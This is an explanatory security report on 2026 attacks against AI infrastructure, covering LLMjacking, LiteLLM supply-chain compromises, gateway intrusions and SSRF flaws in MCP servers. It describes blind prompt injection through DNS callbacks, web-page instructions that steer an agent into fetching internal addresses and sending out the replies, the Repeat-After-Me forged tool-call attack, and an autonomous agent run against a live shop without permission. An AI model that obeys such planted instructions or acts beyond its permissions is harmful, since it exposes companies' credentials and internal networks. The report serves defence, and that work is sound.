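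The first probes arrived within hours. Over eight weeks between May and July 2026, InferD received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one. Most of this traffic came from people surveying what was online. Almost two-thirds of the requests were for the home page or the list of models, and many senders belonged to known scanning services.

The exception was a set of 601 requests from three addresses, all aimed at the imitation of LiteLLM. They carried a program that would have searched the server for passwords and keys, including in about 80 settings that commonly hold them, and returned what it found inside the server's normal reply. A second version appeared three days after the first, with added support for Microsoft's cloud and for Kubernetes, so someone was still developing the program.

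Wiz's decoys imitated LiteLLM, Ollama, Langflow and other AI tools. At least some of them could run commands, so Wiz's researchers could watch what intruders did after getting in. One intruder hid a miner in a folder named `.claude`, which an administrator would expect to see on a machine where developers use Anthropic's coding tool. Others asked the model behind a gateway for its name. From the answer, they could work out which company's model it was and decide whether to steal the key, use the model or move on.

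Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a third network, with decoy inference servers, gateways and agents spread across several cloud providers and regions. The spread helps Zenity's researchers distinguish internet-wide scans from attacks on one target. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, over a third of them against flaws in LiteLLM.

Some of Zenity's visitors only wanted to use a model, not to break in. One group had configured its five AI agents to use a decoy as a backup for when its normal provider failed, and was running them through it after using up its paid credits. Another attacker used a decoy to run Strix, an autonomous security-testing agent, against a live French online shop. Its instructions were to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

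These totals can't be compared, because one project counts requests and another counts attack attempts. They also don't show how many real servers attackers have taken over. Each decoy also attracts people who are looking for what it imitates. Visitors to InferD's Ollama decoy mostly asked for small open models such as Llama 3 and Mistral, but those are the models people expect to find on an Ollama server.

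Skilled attackers may be missing from the data. InferD answers in milliseconds where a real model would take seconds, and it cannot solve simple problems, so anyone who tests it will soon find out that it is not a real model. Nobody used the fake keys InferD offered, and it recorded no agent making a series of tool calls. Hammouchi and Lenzini treat these results as a limit of a short trial on one server, and they rightly do not take them as evidence that such attacks are rare. Honeypots are much better at showing which tools attackers have and how soon they arrive than at showing how common such attacks are.

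### Blind prompt injection

The lookups that scanners tried to trigger on Wiz's decoys are an example of what Wiz calls blind prompt injection. The attacker cannot see what someone else's agent does, because the agent may run a command without mentioning it or may reply to another user. The attacker therefore needs to receive a signal through another channel.

That channel is usually DNS, the system that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address. When a computer looks up an unfamiliar name, the query eventually reaches a server run by whoever controls that domain. The attacker makes up a different name for each target, within a domain whose lookups they can see. Each prompt includes an instruction for the agent to run a command that contacts the name made up for that target. A lookup then shows which target ran the command. Free public services built for security testers provide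 such domains.

If a target stays silent, the attacker can't tell whether its agent refused the instruction or has no command-line tool. In the successful sessions on Wiz's decoys, the attackers then had the machine fetch further commands from the text-sharing site Pastebin. Hosting the commands there kept them out of the application's logs and let the attackers change them at any time. The sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner.

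The signalling method is older than AI agents, and both ShadowRay campaigns used it to find open Ray servers. Triggering the lookup with an ordinary sentence is new. But Wiz only inferred the prompts, and some of the affected tools can run commands without a model, so part of this activity may have been conventional command injection.

### How LLMjacking works

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for attacks that used stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. Attackers now also use open servers, which require no credentials. In a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which the firm Pillar Security observed between December 2025 and January 2026, attackers found open servers and sold access to them.

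Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe an operation with three parts. A network of scanners looked for open Ollama and vLLM servers, chatbots without a login and other AI services. A second set of machines tested what the scanners had found. They tried placeholder API keys, which developers use in testing and forget to replace, then checked which models were available and how good the answers were. Finally, a marketplace sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and took payment in cryptocurrency and through PayPal.

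In this kind of trade, buyers send requests to the seller's server, which forwards them using whichever stolen key or open machine is working, so buyers don't need to know where the computing comes from. If one owner cuts off access, the seller can switch to another key or machine. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reports that buyers include people banned by a model provider and people in sanctioned countries.

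Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, which the company says averaged 972 a day. Those sessions came from several groups, so they do not measure the size of Bizarre Bazaar. By late January, a separate campaign looking for MCP servers accounted for 60% of the traffic. The link between the scanners and the marketplace is partly an inference. The marketplace's machines usually tested a server two to eight hours after a scan, but Cohen and Fogel acknowledge that its operators may have been reading public scan results instead of running the scanners.

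### An attack tool that ran on someone else's model

Attackers can also use stolen computing to build better attacks. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig was monitoring an open Ollama server when someone connected an automated hacking tool to it. Clark (2026) explains in *LLMjacking evolved* that the tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request, which exposed most of the tool's design.

The tool broke an attack into stages. It identified the software on a target, matched it with known vulnerabilities, wrote code to test them, searched stolen files for passwords and looked for ways to gain higher privileges. The password stage ran well over a hundred times. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and ordinary code checked whether it had worked. To defend against prompt injection, the tool also told the model to treat any text from the target as data, not as instructions.

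The requests named at least seven models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that Ollama does not offer. The operator had apparently built the tool to work with any provider and then switched it to a free server. An attack of this kind can require hundreds of model calls, and calls to the open server were free and had no quota.

The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and three more followed on 14 June. During the first day the operator added some stages and rewrote others, which suggests the tool was still in development. All its targets were on private practice networks, so Sysdig did not see it attack a real victim. Clark allows that the tool may have a legitimate purpose, although using someone else's server without permission is not legitimate. The Strix session on Zenity's decoy is better evidence that people already use stolen computing to direct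 such tools at real websites.

### What a victim can lose

In 2024 Sysdig modelled a worst case in which a victim of stolen cloud credentials would pay $46,000 a day. Suppose a thief starts using a company's key at that rate at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday. The thief has 63 hours, so the bill is

63 ÷ 24 × $46,000 = $120,750.

Sysdig later raised its estimate to more than $100,000 a day for an expensive model, Claude 3 Opus. At that rate, the same weekend would cost over $262,000. Both estimates are upper limits based on 2024 models and prices, and most thefts probably cost much less.

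The owner of an open server loses computing capacity instead of getting such a bill. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the rental price of an A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour. At that rate, eight cost $576 to $768 a day, and if intruders take 60% of the capacity, the owner loses about $350 to $460 of that. The owner may notice only that the models have become slower, or may rent more machines to compensate.

### Closing open servers and limiting the loss

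The most useful defence is for software to require a login by default. Hou and colleagues recommend that developers make every service listen only on loopback, which accepts connections only from the same machine, unless the user chooses otherwise. They also recommend protecting sensitive functions, even in test systems. Ollama's users have to add a login themselves, usually with a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests first and passes on only the authorised ones. Ray's users can turn on its token authentication. A login would have stopped nearly all the casual use described here, but it doesn't help if the key is a well-known placeholder or someone has stolen it.

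A private network protects servers whose software has no login. Bishop Fox (2023) advises running Ray on an isolated network and letting staff in through a separate, guarded machine. Isolation has the same weakness as trusting messages inside a cluster, so operators should not rely on it alone. They should also scan their own addresses from outside the network. After ShadowRay, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether an outside server can reach a cluster's ports (*Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022 new verification tooling available*). Anyscale warns that the tool cannot account for every network's set-up, so a clean result does not prove that a cluster is safe.

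Spending limits help most against stolen keys. With a firm limit of $500 a day, the weekend theft above would cost at most $2,000, because it touches four calendar days. An alert that only sends an email on Friday night might save nothing. However, a thief can use up a firm limit and leave the company's own customers without service until the next day. A self-hosted server has no bill to cap, but its operator can limit how many requests each user makes.

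Alerts on unusual use can catch what a spending limit misses, if they rely on data that the intruder does not control. On one cluster in the second ShadowRay campaign, Ray's dashboard showed GPU use of 0% while a hidden miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. Measurements from the host or the cloud provider are harder to falsify. Clark points out that the owner of a forgotten open server is usually not watching it. Operators therefore need an inventory of their AI servers before they set up alerts.

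Limits on outgoing traffic stop many attacks after the first step. An inference server seldom needs to contact anything except its model source, and if it can reach nothing else, an intruder cannot download a miner or connect it to a mining pool. DNS needs its own restrictions, because a company's name server may pass on the lookup that a blind prompt injection depends on, even if a firewall blocks other connections. These limits don't stop a stranger who only wants the model's answers, because the server sends those back over the connection the stranger opened. The password-stealing program aimed at InferD would have used the same route, so operators need to inspect replies as well as new connections.

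## AI gateways: the attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

An AI gateway may hold the keys for every provider a company uses, and a thief with just one of those keys can run up a large bill over a weekend. In 2026 attackers twice got malware into official releases of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. They also exploited at least three flaws in gateways that companies were already running.

### What a gateway stores

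An application that uses LiteLLM identifies itself with a virtual key issued by the gateway. The gateway looks up the key in its database, checks what the holder may do, and forwards the request with the company's real key for the chosen provider. DevToCash's tutorial *Run a LiteLLM Proxy on Kubernetes as the LLM Gateway* (2026) gives each AI agent a virtual key tied to one team, a list of permitted models and a monthly budget. The agent never receives the provider's key, and if it gets stuck in a loop, it gets an error message when the budget runs out.

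This is safer than giving every application a copy of the provider keys, but it puts several kinds of secret in one place.

| Secret | Purpose | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keys | Pay for requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Use the models directly, at the company's expense |
| Master key | Administers the gateway | Issue new virtual keys and change settings |
| Virtual keys | Identify a team or agent | Use the permitted models until the budget runs out |
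| Database address and password | Let the gateway reach its own records | Read or copy the stored keys and settings |

A thief who has the provider keys no longer needs the gateway, so switching it off doesn't stop the spending. The company has to cancel the keys with each provider, and every application behind the gateway stops working until the gateway has new ones.

Keys can also leak from a gateway without an attack. In an incident report dated 18 March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a problem with custom guardrails, the filters that customers write to check requests. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could log it with the sender's key in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs could then read the key, as could anyone with access to a connected monitoring system.

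### March: poisoned releases

The first malicious releases came from a supply-chain attack, in which attackers reach victims through software the victims choose to install. The attack started with Trivy, an Aqua Security scanner that developers use to check their software for known flaws.

Developers often run Trivy in a build pipeline, an automated system that tests, packages and publishes each new version of a program. The pipeline needs credentials for the sites where it publishes, so a tool running inside it may be able to read those credentials.

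In late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline on GitHub and stole a privileged token. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* attributes this step to an autonomous AI bot called hackerbot-claw. Aqua Security disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but acknowledges in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it missed some. The replacement also took a few days. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, an attacker whose token still worked could have copied the new credentials during that time.

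On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed its GitHub Action, a ready-made step that other projects add to their pipelines. Projects usually refer to such a step by a version tag, which the step's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to their own code, which collected secrets and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

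LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain that all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe a poisoned copy of Trivy read these credentials during a scan. On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the public index for Python packages.

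The malware in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8 also included a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Whenever Python starts, it reads the `.pth` files in the folder of installed packages. These files normally list extra places to look for code, but Python also executes certain lines in them. The malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives the package installer pip and a code editor's language tools as examples.

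Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that the malware gathered environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's. The malware also installed a background service that regularly fetched further instructions. If it found a usable Kubernetes token, it could start privileged containers and spread from one machine to the whole cluster.

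A bug in the malware led to the attack's discovery. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, the malware kept starting new processes until the machine crashed. This probably happened because each new Python process ran the `.pth` file again. The advisory on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of the company FutureSearch with reporting the attack.

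Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) links to Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because automated builds may download the same package many times a day.

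Many people got the malware without choosing a new version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations requested the latest release. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Someone could therefore install an agent framework and get the malware with it. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because its build used pinned versions.

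The malicious code in Trivy's GitHub Action contained a comment naming it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems, including open Ray dashboards, and researchers have linked it to ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. Aqua notes that someone else could have planted the name, but considers the attribution plausible because the tools and targets resemble the group's earlier ones. Datadog links the LiteLLM releases to the same campaign. Between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, the attackers spread a worm through npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, and wrote a script that erased Kubernetes machines whose settings suggested they were in Iran. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, they poisoned Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

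### April: an SQL injection before login

LiteLLM published a clean release, 1.83.0, on 30 March. That version had a separate flaw, CVE-2026-42208, which affected every release from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.

According to Positive Technologies' *Litellm · Litellm · CVE-2026-42208*, LiteLLM inserted the key a caller sent into the text of a database query, so the database would run any commands sent in place of a key. An attacker didn't need an account, because a gateway has to look up a key before it can tell whether the caller is genuine. The attacker could read or change the tables that held the provider credentials, the gateway's settings and its virtual keys.

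This was ordinary SQL injection, so unlike prompt injection it had a complete fix. A researcher reported it through LiteLLM's bug bounty programme, according to Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update*. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.83.7 and published an advisory afterwards.

infosecge, a security site, relays Sysdig's finding that the first attack came at 16:17 UTC on 26 April, about 36 hours after the advisory became discoverable. The attacker went straight for the table of credentials. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* notes that this was the second attack on LiteLLM in five weeks. The 26th was a Sunday, so a team that worked Monday to Friday had almost no working time between the advisory and the attack. Only teams that had already installed the new version as a routine update were safe.

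### June: a connection test that ran any command

LiteLLM can also connect agents to MCP servers, and it let users test a server's settings before saving them. For a local server, the settings include the command that starts it, and the test ran that command without checking it. This vulnerability, CVE-2026-42271, let anyone who could log in run any command on the gateway. Other products start MCP servers in the same way, and their makers dispute whether doing so is a flaw.

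A second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could let attackers get past the login in some LiteLLM configurations. It was in Starlette, a Python web toolkit, and let requests bypass the toolkit's check of the Host header, the line in a web request that names the site the sender wants. In June CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Wiz reports that other researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks that use both flaws.

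On Wiz's decoys, attackers entered a command that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner, started it and deleted the folder it came from. The command then replied as a real MCP server would, so LiteLLM reported a successful connection while the miner kept running and left almost nothing on disk. The attackers also retrieved the output of their commands through the protocol by placing it in the description of a fake tool, which LiteLLM requested as part of the test.

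Wiz had found another flaw, CVE-2026-59822, in the part of LiteLLM that controls access to MCP servers. When a login token was invalid, the program returned an empty user record instead of an error. The empty record contained no restrictions, so the caller got full access. Any token worked, even a single letter, and attackers sent one-letter tokens to Wiz's decoys to ask which models were available.

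Obsidian Security disclosed three more flaws in June that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and then run commands on the server. Penligent, a security company, reports that Obsidian scored the combination at 9.9. Obsidian also demonstrated that an intruder who controls a gateway may be able to rewrite the models' answers. A forged answer in a chat window might only mislead someone, but one sent to an agent can include a tool call, which the agent may carry out with its own permissions.

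### August: inside a compromised gateway

In August 2026 Microsoft described an intrusion into a company's LiteLLM gateway. It has high confidence that the attackers probably got in by exploiting the exposed gateway. It is more cautious about the exact route, and finds the evidence consistent with the two flaws that attackers combined in June. From there the intrusion went through six stages:

1. **Secrets from the environment.** The attackers read the environment variables of the gateway's main process and picked out anything that looked like a key, token or password. This gave them provider keys, the master key and the database address. Their program had three ways to send the results out, in case the network blocked one.
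2. **A disguised program.** They downloaded a second program, named it `python3` and started it with settings that made it look like a normal Linux service.
3. **A look around.** This program checked whether it could become root without a password, which ports were open, and whether other intruders' miners were running.
4. **Mining.** The attackers prepared the processor for mining and deleted rival miners' entries from the machine's list of scheduled jobs.
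5. **The database.** They used the stolen address to connect to the gateway's PostgreSQL database in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys and sent the contents out in small pieces.
6. **A way back in.** They added their own SSH key to a service account, which would let them log in again later. They also hid files, marked some as unchangeable and set programs to restart themselves.

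An administrator was most likely to notice the miner, because it slows the machine down. But the attackers had taken the keys before they started mining. An administrator who only deleted the miner and patched LiteLLM would have left the attackers with working provider keys and possibly an SSH login.

Some of the attackers' code was unusually tidy, with comments and fallbacks for missing components. Microsoft says this could be a sign of AI assistance but draws no conclusion about who or what wrote the code.

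### RAGFlow and Kestra

Microsoft investigated two other intrusions at about the same time. RAGFlow is a program that finds relevant passages in a company's documents and gives them to a model. Like a gateway, it stores keys for model providers.

The attackers first made RAGFlow's server fetch a web address of their choice (server-side request forgery), apparently to test whether it would. Several days later they were running code inside the RAGFlow container. Microsoft has high confidence that the exposed application was the probable entry point, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let the attackers run code. It lists several published flaws as possibilities.

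The attackers installed a hidden hook to steal keys, rather than a miner. They added it to the function that RAGFlow runs when a customer enters a provider key, and changed the startup files so that it would load with the program. The hook sent them a copy of each new key, with the provider's name and the model. It suppressed its own errors, so saving a key still appeared to work.

A company that learned of the stolen keys had to clean the application before replacing them. Replacing stolen keys at once is normally good advice, but here the hook would have captured the new keys too. A restart would not remove the hook if the altered files survived it. Building a new container from a clean image would remove it, unless the new container used storage that held the altered files.

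Kestra runs workflows, which are series of automated tasks such as copying data between systems. Microsoft says in its detailed account, with high confidence, that the attackers probably used CVE-2026-49869, a flaw that let them bypass Kestra's login. In its summary, Microsoft is more cautious and describes the flaw as relevant context. Once inside, the attackers didn't need a second flaw to run commands, because Kestra ran the workflow they created as it would any other.

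The Kestra container also had access to the Docker socket. The attackers used it to list the other containers on the host and read their environment variables, which can include cloud keys and database passwords. Access to the socket is usually enough to take over the host, since a program can tell Docker to start a new container with access to the host's files. Microsoft reports only that the attackers read data this way. The attackers also installed a cryptocurrency miner. Later they ran a script that collected more data and saved it in Kestra's storage, where it would attract less attention than a new file.

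A security vendor chose to publish these three cases, so they show how such attacks can work but not how often they happen. They suggest that attackers adapt to each product. The attackers looked for keys in a database in LiteLLM, on a settings page in RAGFlow and in neighbouring containers in Kestra.

### October: a malicious release with a valid signature

On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built, signed and published version 1.107.0 containing a credential stealer. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared about two hours after the release. LiteLLM confirmed the attack later that day, and other companies soon analysed the malware.

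*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports two files that ran whenever Python started. One, a `.pth` file like the one in March, stole credentials, and the other was a backdoor. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), also describes theft through startup hooks and code loaded from a remote server. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the stealer took provider keys from the gateway's database as well as the usual cloud credentials, SSH keys and browser passwords.

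The attack began with a mistake almost five months earlier. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstruct the steps:

1. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key for the company's agent platform, an experimental tool with which AI agents proposed changes to code. Staff soon removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled this one.
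2. On 10 October the attacker logged in to the platform with it. The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which gave the attacker full control of all the company's code.
3. The attacker ran jobs in LiteLLM's build system to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. On other internal systems the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.
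4. The attacker tried to make the release pipeline fetch its package from a malicious source, but could not get the change approved. The owner's token let the attacker switch off the approval rule.
5. A release normally required approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

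Jensen and Wang note that someone with the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate accounts to avoid leaving a suspicious trail.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attackers published | Uploaded directly with stolen credentials | Used LiteLLM's own pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | 40 minutes or 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
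| Official public Docker images | Safe | Malicious for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, replaced its permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones and started to sign its Docker images. Those changes made it harder to publish a fake release from outside. They did not help in October, when the attacker controlled the pipeline and the image carried its genuine signature. A customer who checked the signature would have concluded that the image was safe. LiteLLM later replaced its signing key, and in November it moved to signing without a stored key. This leaves no stored key to steal, but an attacker who hijacked the pipeline could probably still obtain a valid signature.

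In both cases, someone already knew about the exposed credentials. Aqua replaced most of its credentials after the February breach, and LiteLLM had the leaked master key on a list. Better technical controls on publishing would have made the attacks harder, but finishing those two clean-ups might have prevented them.

### Familiar crimes and specialised tools

Intruders have mined cryptocurrency, added SSH keys and deleted rivals' software on ordinary web servers for years. The March campaign wasn't aimed at AI in particular either. TeamPCP reached LiteLLM because LiteLLM used Trivy, and TeamPCP's malware looked for cloud credentials and wallets, as it would have at any software company.

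Like gateways, password vaults and build pipelines hold many keys in one place. Companies usually guard a password vault closely, but a team may set up a gateway in an afternoon to try a few models, and the whole company may then come to depend on it. A gateway also has to accept requests from many applications, so it is harder to hide than a vault.

The clearest change is in the attackers' tools. The intruders in Microsoft's case knew which of LiteLLM's tables held keys, and the October malware also read the gateway's database. On Wiz's decoys, attackers looked for the master key in the variables of LiteLLM's Python code, because the key was not in any file on the disk. Wiz describes this as reading the key from the running process, but the command it published starts a new Python process. That process normally gets its own copy of the variables, not the server's, so the method may often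 have returned nothing. Whoever wrote the command had still studied LiteLLM's code. The intruders in Microsoft's case used a simpler method, reading the main process's environment, which works whenever an operator supplies the key as an environment variable.

### Protecting a gateway

Microsoft advises companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0 secrets stores". Tier 0 is its term for the systems that control everything else, such as the servers that manage every login in a Windows network. In practice, this means keeping the gateway's management pages off the internet, requiring a login for everything, patching quickly, running the gateway under an account with few rights and putting the database on a private network. A private network would have limited what an outsider could do with a stolen database address, but the intruders Microsoft described connected from the gateway itself, which needs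 access to the database to work.

A managed secret store keeps keys in a separate service and gives them to the gateway on request, so they don't need to be in environment variables, which the attackers read first. The store can also record each request and replace keys regularly. It can't hide a key from an intruder who controls the gateway, because the gateway must have the key in memory to use it. The intruder may also be able to request more keys from the store. Cornelißen notes that the October malware requested the cloud machine's own credentials, which many machines use to get keys from their secret store.

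Virtual keys with limits are most useful when a key is stolen from an application. If a virtual key has a budget of $200 a month, a thief can spend about $200 with it. The limit doesn't apply to someone who steals the provider key behind the virtual key, so the company also needs a spending limit with the provider. It can also run separate gateways for separate departments, each with its own provider keys. A breach of one gateway then exposes fewer keys, though the company has more servers to patch.

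Pinning, or fixing the exact version of each package, would have kept out both poisoned releases. PyPI recommends lock files, which also record a hash, a short fingerprint of each package's contents. The installer refuses a package whose contents have changed since the developer recorded the hash. But a matching hash doesn't mean the package is safe. As Snyk points out, the March malware passed pip's integrity checks because the attackers had published it with real credentials. For build pipelines, Aqua recommends referring to each outside step by the hash of its code, since an attacker can move a version tag to different code.

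PyPI also suggests a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, say, three days old. Both poisoned LiteLLM releases were gone within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked them. But attackers exploited the April flaw 36 hours after its advisory, when a company that waited three days for every update would still have been vulnerable. PyPI acknowledges the conflict and notes that some update tools skip the cooldown for security fixes. This exemption is the best compromise available, but it depends on someone labelling the fix correctly.

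LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can turn a public fix into an attack before users have upgraded. To give its customers a head start, it has since October put fixes for the most severe flaws in a private registry before publishing them. Teams with access can patch before a fix is public, but everyone else gets it at the same time as the attackers. The registry also becomes a valuable target, because it contains fixes for flaws that most gateways still have.

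An alert when the gateway starts a shell, a downloader or an unexpected Python process is probably the easiest way to catch an intruder. Microsoft and Wiz both recommend it, since a gateway's normal work is to pass on requests. In Microsoft's case, such a process was the earliest strong sign of trouble. The alert would also work against attacks that use undiscovered flaws. It would produce false alarms on a gateway that starts local MCP servers, and it would have missed the April attack, which ran inside the database. It may also come too late to save the keys, because an intruder can read them in seconds. Someone should therefore respond to each alert by cancelling every key the gateway held and checking that they no longer work.

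## MCP servers: forged requests at Google, JPMorgan and others

MCP servers have many of the same flaws as ordinary web services. One is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, often one inside the server's own network. Attackers also used SSRF on RAGFlow.

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that five organisations had repaired SSRF flaws in their MCP servers: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, says he reported all five.

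### How an address becomes a request from inside

Suppose a company's assistant has a tool that fetches a web page and returns the text. The tool's only input is an address, and its MCP server runs in the company's cloud. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page that the assistant will read. They tell the model to fetch another address, which belongs to a machine inside the company's network.
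2. The model generates a tool call containing that address.
3. The MCP server sends the request. The firewall at the edge of the network does not stop it, because the request starts inside.
4. The internal machine replies, because its operator let it accept any caller on the network.
5. The reply goes into the model's input. The attacker's instructions can then tell the model to send it out, for example as part of another web address.

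If the MCP server is open to the internet, the attacker can call the tool directly and read the reply.

Attackers often target the cloud metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which gave Wiz's researchers a way into Hugging Face's cluster. CloudSEK, which sells monitoring for AI systems, says one customer's MCP server had no login, and that an attack that included SSRF led from there to working Amazon cloud credentials and database secrets. CloudSEK does not name the customer, so outsiders can't check the account.

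*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Repeat-After-Me. The attacker writes out a complete tool call, in the format the agent's software recognises, and asks the model to repeat it. The model copies the text, and the software runs the copy as a genuine call. The attack worked in all six agent frameworks tested, including LangGraph and CrewAI. A server therefore can't trust an argument just because it came from the company's own agent.

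A server can defend against this by checking the address before it sends a request and refusing internal addresses, but attackers have two old ways around a simple check.

A redirect is a reply that gives a page's new address, and many programs follow it automatically. The attacker submits the address of a public website, which passes the check. The website then redirects the server to an internal address without a second check.

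DNS rebinding exploits the delay between the check and the request. The attacker owns a domain and controls the DNS server that answers for it. That server returns a harmless public IP address when the MCP server looks up the domain to check it, then an internal address when the MCP server looks it up again to connect. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, like the first flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

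### Google's toolbox

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases connects agents to databases and other services. Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw, CVE-2026-14540. According to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), the toolbox sanitized callers' input but handled redirects unsafely.

The attacker needed to control only the path, the part of a web address after the site's name. Even if the operator had chosen the site, the attack could work if that site had an open redirect, a page that forwards visitors to whatever address the link contains. A crafted path could lead to such a page, and the toolbox would follow the redirect anywhere because it did not restrict redirects or check the destination's IP address.

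Google's fix added protection against DNS rebinding, along with lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges. The lists let a company give the toolbox access to some internal services, which a ban on all internal addresses would prevent.

Google gave the flaw its severity score of 8.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) had no separate assessment when the entry appeared on 30 July. Google scored the flaw as seriously harming the toolbox but not other systems, which is odd for SSRF, since attackers use it mainly to reach other systems. The score is also lower because nobody had reported an exploit. CISA listed no exploitation on 31 July, but that was so soon after publication that it is little evidence that attackers weren't using the flaw.

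Google had fixed a different DNS rebinding problem in the toolbox two months earlier. DNS rebinding lets a malicious page in a user's browser reach a server on the user's own machine or network. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026), Google had added settings to limit which websites could connect to the toolbox, but accidentally left in a line that allowed all of them. The flaw affected only users of an older connection method.

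### JPMorgan's two tools

JPMorgan publishes an MCP server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetch content. According to Mohiuddin, one tool checked each address against a list of permitted domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so JPMorgan's changes probably introduced the flaw. vLLM had a similar gap, because it enforced its ban on running a model's own code in some places but not others.

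Weaviate's fix restricted one module's settings to Google's own addresses. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, fetched addresses that came with the data. In such a case, an attacker might be able to plant an address in a dataset and wait for someone's agent to open it.

The evidence for Google's flaw is the strongest, because Google published the record and credited Mohiuddin. The details about JPMorgan, including its confirmation, its fix and the medium severity rating, come from Mohiuddin's own account, as does the description of Weaviate's fix. He also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings in October. An open finding is an unresolved report and does not establish that an attacker could reach veterans' records.

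In May, Mohiuddin had predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all make this mistake. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the five fixes confirm his prediction. The fixes show that the mistake is easy to make in very different organisations. But they don't show how common it is, because Mohiuddin chose which servers to examine and a list of repaired servers leaves out those that had no flaw.

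The security company BlueRock found a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts files and web pages to text. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, Microsoft replied that the risk was not significant because a user would have to misuse the feature deliberately. Microsoft's argument is reasonable if a person types in the address, but less so if an agent picks it after reading an untrusted web page.

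### How common are flawed servers?

Wiz reports that at least 80% of cloud environments have an MCP server, but only about 4% expose one to the internet. Internal servers may still be vulnerable, because prompt injection can reach them through the agents that use them.

BlueRock examined more than 7,000 public MCP servers for SSRF and considered 36.7% potentially vulnerable. Some of these may not be vulnerable, because a server that accepts addresses may still check them properly.

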